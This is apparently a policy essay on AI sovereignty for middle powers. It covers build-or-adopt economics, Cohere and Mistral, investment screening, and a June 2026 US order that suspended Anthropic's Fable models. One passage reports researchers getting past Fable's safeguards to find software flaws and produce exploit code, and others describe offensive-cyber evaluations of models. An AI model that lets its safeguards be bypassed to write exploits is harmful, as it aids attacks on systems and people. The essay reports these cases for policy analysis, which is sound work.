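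## Should a middle power build its own models or adopt foreign ones?

A country that hosts a foreign data centre still needs models to run in it. It can buy access from an American developer, download an open-weight model or pay its own companies to train one. Aidan Gomez argues in Fortune (2026) that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems they control. He has a commercial interest in this argument, as chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells such systems. Whether he is right depends largely on what a model costs and how much the second-best one can earn.

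### The economics of coming second

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, which is within that range at a factor of about 2.4 a year.

Serving one more customer costs very little compared with training a model. Suppose a developer keeps $10 a month from each subscriber after paying for the computing that the subscriber uses. It would need about 9 million subscribers for a year to pay for the leading training run of 2026. For the leading run of 2028 it would need 55 million, which is more than Canada's population of about 41 million. A developer that relies on a protected home market cannot spread the cost over as many customers as one that sells worldwide.

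Arriving late makes this harder, because prices fall quickly once several companies can offer the same ability. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Better methods also make training cheaper, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

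If both rates still held, a developer that matched a leading model a year late would need about a third of the computing power but could charge only a twentieth of the original price. At four months late, it would need about 70 per cent of the computing power and could charge less than 40 per cent of the price. This is only a rough guide, because the price figures come from a highly competitive part of the market and low prices attract more customers. But it explains how a company can be technically close to the leaders and still earn far less.

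### Four aims that governments confuse

Politicians often use "sovereign AI" or "frontier AI" for projects with very different costs and benefits.

| Aim | What it takes | What the country gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the frontier | A series of leading models and a computing cluster costing billions of dollars | Its own frontier developer | No middle power |
| Fast following | A steady fraction of the leaders' spending | A general model to fall back on | South Korea's frontier project |
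| Specialised or local-language models | Good data and moderate computing | Better results in one language or industry | Taiwan's TAIDE, Noetra in Japan |
| Running open-weight models at home | Chips and engineers, but no large training run | Private data and a service that others cannot switch off | Any country with a data centre |

Only a country with models at the frontier would have its own say in how companies build them. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst counts Canada and France, along with the United States and China, as the countries at the frontier. In practice, Canada and France are funding something closer to fast following.

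Local-language models often depend on foreign ones. Singapore's SEA-LION project, which serves the languages of South-East Asia, has adapted models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This gives Singapore models that handle Thai or Indonesian well without wasting money on training everything from scratch. But the adapted models get most of their general ability from the foreign originals.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can control inference, data and how they use models, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. Running an open-weight model has also become much easier. The software developer Simon Willison noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below a DeepSeek model with more than 60 times as many parameters (Willison (2026)). A model of 27 billion parameters fits on a single H100 chip, so a hospital could run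 one on its own premises.

### Is Cohere a viable developer?

Gomez co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He founded Cohere in Toronto two years later with Frosst and Ivan Zhang. The company has largely left the consumer market to its American rivals. It sells its Command models and a workplace assistant called North to businesses and governments, which can run them on their own computers.

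Cohere had revenue of $240 million in 2025, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Other coverage describes this figure as annual recurring revenue, which projects current contracts over a full year, so the company may have received less. Even the full $240 million would have paid for less than a quarter of the leading training run of 2026.

Cohere says its recurring revenue rose by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026 (Dina, 2026, in *‘Frontier fatalism’*). That is about a 2.65-fold increase, barely faster than the projected growth in the cost of a leading training run. Cohere could keep growing this quickly and still be almost as far from affording such a run as it is now.

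Cohere also says it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. Unless it has changed how it counts customers, this implies that it had only about 15 before and that its average revenue per customer has fallen by almost 90%. Purchases by large Canadian banks such as RBC and TD are good evidence of demand, because these banks could easily buy from American companies instead. Bell's purchases are weaker evidence, because it is also an investor in Cohere.

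In October Cohere began a funding round of up to C$7 billion (US$5 billion), which would value it at C$35.7 billion. If the government invests its full C$1.6 billion on those terms, it will own about 4.5 per cent. The round would pay for four leading training runs at 2026 prices but not for one in 2028, and Cohere also needs the money for other things. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that the company plans to invest C$4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. That averages roughly US$570 million a year, or half the projected price of one leading run in 2026.

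### The combination with Aleph Alpha

On 16 September Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that had once hoped to become a European rival to OpenAI. Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and has moved from frontier models to software that fits AI into customers' existing systems (CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026)). Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl, planned to invest €500 million and supply computing through its cloud business. It is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips.

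According to Cohere, the combined company will use Cohere's name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal needed regulators' approval when the companies signed it. It makes sense for both companies because it gives Cohere a route to German public bodies and Aleph Alpha better models. Canada's condition that the company keep a Canadian headquarters allows for a second one abroad. If the Canadian and German governments wanted different things from the company, neither would have sole control.

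Mistral has followed a similar path in Paris. One of its founders, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind. The company became known for open-weight models before it focused on businesses and governments. In September 2026, it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and a European Commission fund co-led it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). ASML had become Mistral's largest shareholder a year earlier.

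Gomez says Cohere is now the largest AI company outside the United States and China. At current exchange rates, Mistral is valued at about $24 billion, while Cohere is valued at $20.5 billion before the new investment and $25.5 billion if it raises the full amount. The claim therefore depends on investment that Cohere may not have received yet. Valuations also reflect what investors expect from a company's business, and both companies could succeed at selling software to banks without a frontier model.

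### What independent tests show

Cohere's Command A+ scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in May, in line with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models (Artificial Analysis, *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). This put it well behind models that customers had been able to buy for months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51 when the current series of the index launched at the start of the year (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led the index in early June with 61.4 (MEO Advisors, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026).

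Cohere's Command A+ ranked first on one test for avoiding false answers, because it usually gave no answer when it lacked the fact, but it answered only 9 per cent of the test's questions correctly. A bank may well prefer a fast model that often gives no answer to a more capable one that gives false answers, which helps to explain why Cohere has customers.

Cohere compares less well with free models. Qwen scored 52 in August, 15 points more than Command A+, although the testers may have revised the index between the two tests. A Canadian agency that wanted the most capable model it could run on its own computers would have had little technical reason to choose Command A+.

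Average scores can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a simulated break-in to a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the whole task once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Small weaknesses at each step add up on long tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski still think the gap in cyber abilities is narrowing.

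### Should a country settle for being a fast follower?

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht objects to fast following partly on financial grounds. If following always costs a fixed percentage of what the leaders spend, the bill grows as fast as theirs, while most of the revenue goes to them. He is more worried about politics. He expects a failing national project to drag on, because ministers who have spent hundreds of millions on it would rather wait another year than admit a mistake. Meanwhile, they may force public services to use it. He complains that French civil servants start meetings struggling with an official video-call tool, then give up and use the phone.

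South Korea's AI for All service limits foreign models to 20 per cent, so its users will get a worse service if the Korean models are worse.

The economics blog Silicon Continent argues that Europe should follow the frontier more cheaply, staying several tiers behind to keep some choice of supplier in an uncertain market. One reader expects most customers, who have limited budgets, to choose older, cheaper models, much as they keep old phones and cars. Another objects that if competition makes frontier models cheap, Europe should let the Americans compete and support companies that use their models.

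In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubted that Washington would tolerate an allied follower whose open models were only four months behind American ones. He said this would give American officials four months to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states had the same abilities, and American companies four months to earn money from each model before a free one undercut them. Chinese developers already put American companies under this kind of pressure, so an allied follower might add less danger than he suggests. But the United States has more ways to stop an ally, which would probably be training on American chips.

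Leicht sees a use for a modest developer that trails the frontier, such as Mistral. European allies could fall back on it if they lost access to American models, and sharing it among several countries would make it easier to pay for. He sees more promise in building a frontier model jointly, but thinks countries probably won't do it (Reed).

### How Britain and Canada lost their champions

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was Britain's greatest loss of an AI company, but it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise. DeepMind stayed in London and grew. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for its AlphaFold program, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But the company lost more than £450 million in 2018, and the following year its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt. Few British investors would have funded such large losses for so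 long.

The sale also freed talent for new companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which the British government's Sovereign AI fund now backs. But Britain gave up the right to decide what DeepMind's best people work on. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own American laboratory, and the combined group mainly builds Google's Gemini models.

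Element AI was a much weaker company. It raised about US$257 million, including money from Quebec's public pension fund, but struggled to turn its consulting work into products. ServiceNow reportedly paid about US$230 million for it in 2020, kept many of the researchers and ended most of the customer contracts. Montreal kept a research laboratory, and Element AI might not have survived as an independent company anyway.

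Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol, was worth $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it lost about $205 million on revenue of $2.7 million. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than investors had put in. Graphcore's chief executive had asked the British government to reserve part of its supercomputing budget for British chips, but Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, uses Nvidia's. In 2026 Britain began placing advance orders for inference chips, the kind of help Graphcore had wanted. SoftBank has kept Graphcore in Bristol and announced a new engineering campus in India.

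These cases require different policies. Element AI and Graphcore needed customers long before they needed protection from a foreign buyer, whereas DeepMind needed an owner willing to lose money for years.

### Israel's experience of selling

Israel has sold far more technology companies than Britain or Canada, and it remains one of the strongest AI centres outside the United States and China. Its national AI programme is small, with about 1 billion shekels (roughly $270 million) up to 2027 for research, skills, Hebrew and Arabic language tools and a national supercomputer. The government has left most AI regulation to each industry's regulators. It relies on private companies, and the engineers they recruit from the armed forces, for much of the country's strength in AI.

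The best-known sale is that of Mellanox, which makes equipment that connects thousands of chips into one machine. Nvidia bought it for about $7 billion in 2020. By late 2025, Nvidia's networking business, built largely on Mellanox, had revenue of more than $8 billion in a single quarter. In hindsight, the Israeli shareholders sold for far too little. But Nvidia has kept expanding in Israel, where it employs thousands of engineers, and in 2024 it bought two more local companies, Run:ai and Deci.

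Founders who sell a company often start another. Adallom's three founders sold it to Microsoft in 2015 and worked there for several years. They then joined a former Adallom colleague to start Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy for $32 billion in 2025. The investor Avigdor Willenz helped found Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015 and which now designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses to train models. He also helped found Habana Labs, which Intel bought for $2 billion in 2019, but Habana's AI chips sold poorly under Intel.

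Israeli engineers therefore influence how frontier AI is built, but the Israeli government has very little influence because Amazon and Nvidia decide what those engineers make. Selling companies to foreign buyers has put money and skill back into the industry, but it has also left Israel without a large AI company of its own that could use this talent. The cycle also depends on conditions that other countries may lack, including buyers that keep their laboratories in the country and a steady supply of new engineers.

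In Israel, a company that received public research grants must pay the state if it transfers the resulting technology abroad. The charge can reach six times the grants, or three times if enough of the research jobs stay in Israel for several years. The rule allows a sale to go ahead but gives the buyer a reason to keep the laboratory open.

### What investment screening can and cannot do

Investment screening lets a government examine a foreign purchase and impose conditions or block it. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, covers 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and advanced chips. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in one of these sectors. Ministers can also call in other deals for review.

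The British government rarely intervenes in takeovers on national-security grounds. In the year to March 2024 it received more than 900 notifications of deals, imposed conditions on five and blocked none. Its main concern is hostile states. In 2022 it ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, to sell a chip factory in Newport, which an American company then bought. Had this system existed in 2014, it would probably have let Google buy DeepMind, since Google comes from Britain's closest ally.

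Blocking a sale also doesn't replace the buyer's money. A ban would have left Graphcore, which had almost no revenue, looking for new investors. If founders expect ministers to stop them selling, some will set up their companies in Delaware from the start.

The newest gap in takeover screening is that a buyer may be able to get a company's staff and technology without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, without buying its shares. British competition officials decided they could review the arrangement as a merger, and then cleared it. A national security law can also cover the transfer of some technology, but no democracy can easily stop a group of researchers from changing jobs.

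### Leicht and Ball's case for adoption

Leicht and Ball begin by claiming that AI will transform economies and governments at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They expect it to disrupt national industries, weaken or strengthen the state's authority, and change the balance between attack and defence. The evidence so far is mixed, but a country doesn't need to be certain that these changes will happen to prepare for them.

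The argument's second premise is that middle powers do not control whether or how companies build AI, and were never going to win the race to build it. Cohere's finances support this premise. The chip suppliers have some power because they could slow the race, but they cannot easily steer it.

They add that middle powers, unlike the poorest countries, already have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform. By staying out of a race they cannot win, middle powers can put their effort into using AI, and may even use it better than the countries that build it.

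Leicht and Ball's case for adoption depends on governments doing several difficult things. They must secure lasting access to foreign models, reform their public services, find a bottleneck that keeps income flowing, and support citizens if income moves from wages to profits and from their own country to those where AI is built. Leicht and Ball also have an American perspective, and their advice suits American sellers, though that doesn't make it wrong. Ball has worked on AI policy at the White House, and Leicht has co-written a proposal for promoting American AI exports to allies.

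### Do countries that use AI get richer?

Middle powers can lead in using AI. Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 31 per cent in South Korea and 28 per cent in the United States. Building the best models evidently does not guarantee the widest use. The levels are much less certain than the ranking, since the Japanese government's survey for fiscal 2024 put American use at 68.8 per cent.

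Evidence that people use AI is easier to find than evidence of its economic effect. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records, found that chatbots saved users only about 3 per cent of their working time, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

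Nicholas Bloom and other economists surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

All of this research measured models much weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026, and companies usually need years to reorganise around a new technology. The Danish study also partly supports Leicht and Ball's emphasis on institutions, because the share of workers using chatbots rose from 47 to 83 per cent when employers encouraged their use. Still, a government that relies on adoption alone is taking a risk, because the gains have barely begun to appear in national statistics.

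The results also matter for the choice of model. Leicht argues that an economy may need the best AI because small differences in ability could decide which firms win, as microseconds do in high-speed trading. If he is right, a home-grown model that lags by a year could harm the companies that use it. If most firms struggle to benefit from any model, an older, cheaper one will often be good enough. Both can be true in different industries, which is a good reason not to require them all to use one national model.

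### Rents, interruptions and where the profit goes

A country that adopts foreign models pays foreign companies every year. For Britain, a $20 monthly subscription for each of its 34 million workers would cost about $8 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of an economy of about $4 trillion. If AI raised output by the 1.4 per cent that executives expect, Britain would gain $56 billion, nearly seven times the cost. The gain would exceed the cost until the price reached almost $140 per worker each month.

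That looks like a bargain at today's subscription prices, but businesses increasingly pay for AI by use, and agents that work for hours cost far more than a chatbot. The gains would also go to different people from those who lose their jobs. Competition among developers would help keep prices down, so the rents are most worrying if one or two companies pull far ahead.

Since the American directive of June 2026, the more serious objection to adopting foreign models is that access could be interrupted. Home-grown models protect against this, but a country with chips and downloaded open-weight models already has much of that protection. A home-grown developer adds people who can improve the models after foreign releases stop. That may justify maintaining one modest team, perhaps with allies, but it doesn't justify making everyone use its products in normal times.

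Another Silicon Continent reader argues that models are a poor business for everyone. The reader describes the AI industry as a barbell, with lasting profits for makers of scarce hardware at one end and for companies that fit AI into customers' work at the other. Model developers in the middle must keep spending to stay ahead, while customers can switch and open-weight models push down prices. SK Hynix's 80 per cent operating margin and Aleph Alpha's retreat from frontier models to integration software both fit this view well. Cohere has moved in the same direction as Aleph Alpha by turning to business customers.

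The barbell view holds that AI profits go mainly to hardware suppliers and to companies that apply models, rather than to model developers. If it is correct, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands already earn some of the best profits in AI through their chip industries, and a country without such suppliers would do better to build companies that install and adapt models for hospitals, factories and banks. But American companies can compete for that work too, and a model developer with a clear lead could charge more than the barbell view suggests. Canada has committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a model developer, and C$500 million to regional programmes that spread and commercialise AI. On the evidence so far, the regional programmes are at least as likely as the Cohere funding to raise Canadian incomes.

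## Can governments secure reliable access to American frontier models?

A country that adopts foreign models needs some assurance that they will remain available. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, it switched both off for all customers worldwide because of a US government order.

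### What the US government ordered

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an instruction to suspend all access by foreign nationals. But according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement worked like a ban because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no licences.

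Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful residents but includes companies incorporated outside the United States. A German engineer with permanent residence in California could therefore have kept using Fable under the order, but a London bank could not.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

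The weakest part of the government's legal case is the claim that using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers but never the model's weights. Commerce officials advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control such use. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because the rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

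Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that older models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

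None of this had much to do with allies. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests officials may have wanted to stop Fable for Americans too and may have used export controls because they were convenient. Leicht goes further and calls the allies' loss "mere collateral damage" of domestic policy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global (2026)).

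### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers who used the models through other companies' cloud services also lost access.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as US ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls. Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

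The immediate damage was probably small. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses were using the suspended models in production and had to stop mid-task, but Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do much more harm.

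Allied governments had mixed reactions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Some European lawmakers called America's power to do this a "kill switch", according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

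To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate with officials on future models. American officials will get expanded early access to important new models, and Anthropic staff will help test them. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The US government therefore gained influence over Anthropic's future releases, but the published terms gave allied governments no assurance about any future order.

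### What governments have signed with developers

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the British government and Anthropic to explore how AI could help people find government information and services, and to continue research with the AI Security Institute. They also "intend" to look for ways to work together on science, supply chains, support for start-ups and universities, and Anthropic's data on how people use AI, but the memorandum contains no promise to keep any model available.

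OpenAI's agreement with the UK is vaguer. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to help identify uses for AI in government and business, and possible ways to build infrastructure. The work "may include" projects in justice, defence and education, a role in AI Growth Zones, and a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI was able to pause Stargate UK nine months later without breaching the agreement.

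DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) focuses on scientific research and security. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. This is closer to a promise of access than anything in the other two memoranda, but it doesn't cover the general models that businesses use. A separate research agreement, described in UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, provides for shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning.

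Australia asks slightly more of the developer in its agreement with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026. According to the Australian Government (2026), Anthropic will align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. It also "intends to take steps" towards benefiting local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. The two sides plan to exchange technical safety information, study AI's effects on farming, mining, health care and finance, and forecast the region's infrastructure needs.

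Other middle powers have signed narrower agreements. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to work with Japan's AI safety institute on evaluating models, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that covered possible data centres. Canada's best-known memorandum, from August 2025, is with the Canadian developer Cohere.

The three British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and the Australian one is "not intended to have legal effect". They also leave governments free to buy from competitors. Governments gain technical knowledge and direct contact with senior staff, while developers gain goodwill and a chance to learn what public bodies might buy. The two sides make firm commitments later, in ordinary contracts. For example, the British government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with advice for people looking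 for work.

A binding contract would not have kept Fable running in June either, because Anthropic could not lawfully supply it abroad without a licence. The contract might have given customers compensation or a replacement model, but only the US government could have protected them from the order itself.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain had the most promising agreement of that kind. The two governments signed the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, they promise to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", explore secure AI infrastructure and have their AI testing institutes work more closely together. This promise to promote exports is much weaker than a guarantee of supply.

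The deal would also take effect only alongside substantive progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement covering tariffs and other trade barriers. In December 2025 American negotiators used this link to press Britain on food safety standards, and talks on the technology deal stopped. Food standards are politically sensitive in Britain, where there is strong opposition to American practices such as washing chicken in chlorine. By April 2026 Leicht was describing the deal as stalled.

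In the same month that talks stopped, DSIT (2025) was still crediting the deal with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November alone. Companies may have planned much of that investment anyway, as Google had with its data centre at Waltham Cross. The clearest surviving benefit is technical cooperation, such as the two countries' joint tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026, although their testing institutes had worked together before the deal.

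### Who gets the most dangerous models first?

The models best at finding and exploiting software flaws are not available on the open market. Anthropic gives Mythos to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials.

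Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, developers can voluntarily submit their most capable models to the American government for up to 30 days of review before giving them to trusted partners. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models this covers. Allied governments may therefore not know whether a model they want is under review.

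Some allied organisations have still had early access. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the June order still applied to British users. In South Korea, SK Telecom received Mythos. Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours cited a Wired report that this partly prompted the order, because the administration alleged that the company had ties to China.

Access matters because the alternatives are weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Its developers released it in July, so it was not available as a substitute during the June suspension.

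### Which remedies would have helped in June?

Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, written two months before the order, distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: suppliers may raise prices, ration computing power, or cut the country off. Competition between suppliers deals with price rises, and a wide spread of data centres and contracts helps with rationing. For a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic infrastructure for national security work, alongside the shared fallback developer. He would put all this under long-term agreements between governments and developers, covering private companies as well as public bodies.

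He expected a cut-off to be a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's reputation. In June, however, American officials cut off their allies and showed no sign of having considered the damage to their country's reputation.

Woodward and Rogoyski start from the June order and give more practical advice. They want organisations to have two independent suppliers and an open-weight model stored domestically, and to practise switching between them. They also want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies when access stops.

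| Remedy | Effect it would have had in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second American supplier | Useful: OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale, though it restricted GPT-5.6 |
| Notice periods in contracts | Little: the order took effect immediately |
| A data centre at home | None for Fable without a licence, but it could run other models |
| Stored open-weight models | Useful for routine work, less so for advanced cyber defence |
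| Access parity | None, because Americans lost Fable too |
| Prior approval for named allied organisations | Potentially the most useful for Mythos |

Leicht is right that the June episode did not breach access parity, because Americans lost Fable too, but that was partly an accident. Lutnick's order still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans could have kept Fable while British and Japanese customers lost it, and a parity agreement would have conflicted with American law.

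When Mythos returned, approved American organisations could use it for at least four days while foreign partners waited. Leicht prefers shared security standards for such models, under which allied companies would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity and ties to China. Washington would probably set these requirements. SK Telecom's experience suggests why the one on Chinese ties could be contentious.

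A general exemption for allies would have been hard to apply at short notice, because a company that could not tell which users were American could not have told which were Canadian or Russian. Exempting named organisations is much easier, and Lutnick did this for American ones on 26 June. Allied governments could ask the US to add their cyber agencies, power companies and hospitals to such a list before the next order. Any promise to do so would need to bind the Commerce Department, because it can act without consulting the agencies that deal with allies.

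Open-weight models are the only fallback that doesn't need American permission once a country has the weights and chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a frontier model. But the best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which a government could afford more easily than a single hospital could. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise storing the weights locally, because in July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

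They acknowledge that the interruption in June may prove an exception, since access returned quickly and American companies want foreign customers. But they expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They compare this to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis, and European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo was expensive but feasible, while building an equivalent to American frontier models would be much harder. Middle powers therefore have more reason to negotiate over access, though Washington also has less to fear from them leaving.

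## Should middle powers align with the United States or keep Chinese AI as an option?

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so a country that wants a fallback it can use without American permission will probably keep a copy of a Chinese one. The US government, however, is urging its partners to avoid Chinese AI.

### Bandwagoning, balancing and hedging

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt defined balancing as joining other states against the main threat, and bandwagoning as siding with the threat. Evelyn Goh and other scholars of South-East Asia later described hedging, in which a government avoids choosing a side and prepares for several outcomes. A hedging state keeps workable ties with both great powers, or a fallback in case either proves unreliable.

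Writers on AI policy often use "bandwagoning" for any firm commitment to one great power. Walt uses it more precisely, to mean aligning with the power that poses the threat. Japan balances against China when it sides with the United States. Canada would be closer to bandwagoning if it did the same, because it faces American tariffs of 50 per cent on some of its goods. A country that is balancing wants its ally to grow stronger, while one that is bandwagoning may mainly hope for better treatment.

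Chatham House avoids these terms and recommends four strategies, each with its own conditions and costs:

| Strategy | What a country needs | Main cost or risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | An existing industrial strength and a lot of investment | Nobody knows which specialities will matter in the 2030s | Netherlands, Taiwan |
| Align | Something the superpower wants, such as energy or capital | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change | United Arab Emirates |
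| Share | Partners with common threats, mutual trust and enforceable rules | Members may still depend on American suppliers | European Union |
| Hedge | Experts who can make several suppliers' systems work together | Extra expense, and suspicion from every side | Singapore, Japan |

Countries can combine these strategies. Chatham House thinks hedging suits states that face no immediate threat to their existence. Japan is an odd example, because it is close to China and North Korea and relies on American troops. Chatham House advises countries that align to put the terms in writing, including when the superpower may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise to leave. None of the British or Australian agreements with American developers meets that standard.

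### What the United States offers and asks

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an AI export programme. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models, security and applications for particular countries, and federal agencies can help finance them. The buyer gets a complete system quickly, but depends on the United States for more of its AI stack.

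Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this effort. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). By September 2026 Brookings counted 24 signatories, including the European Union, which joined in June after initial French opposition. Canada has not signed, and critics complain that the initiative is unfocused and not binding (Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

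The signatories of Pax Silica say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also agree that it is important to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern" (NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). Protection is easier to turn into specific demands than access, because the United States already has a long list of export controls for its partners to match.

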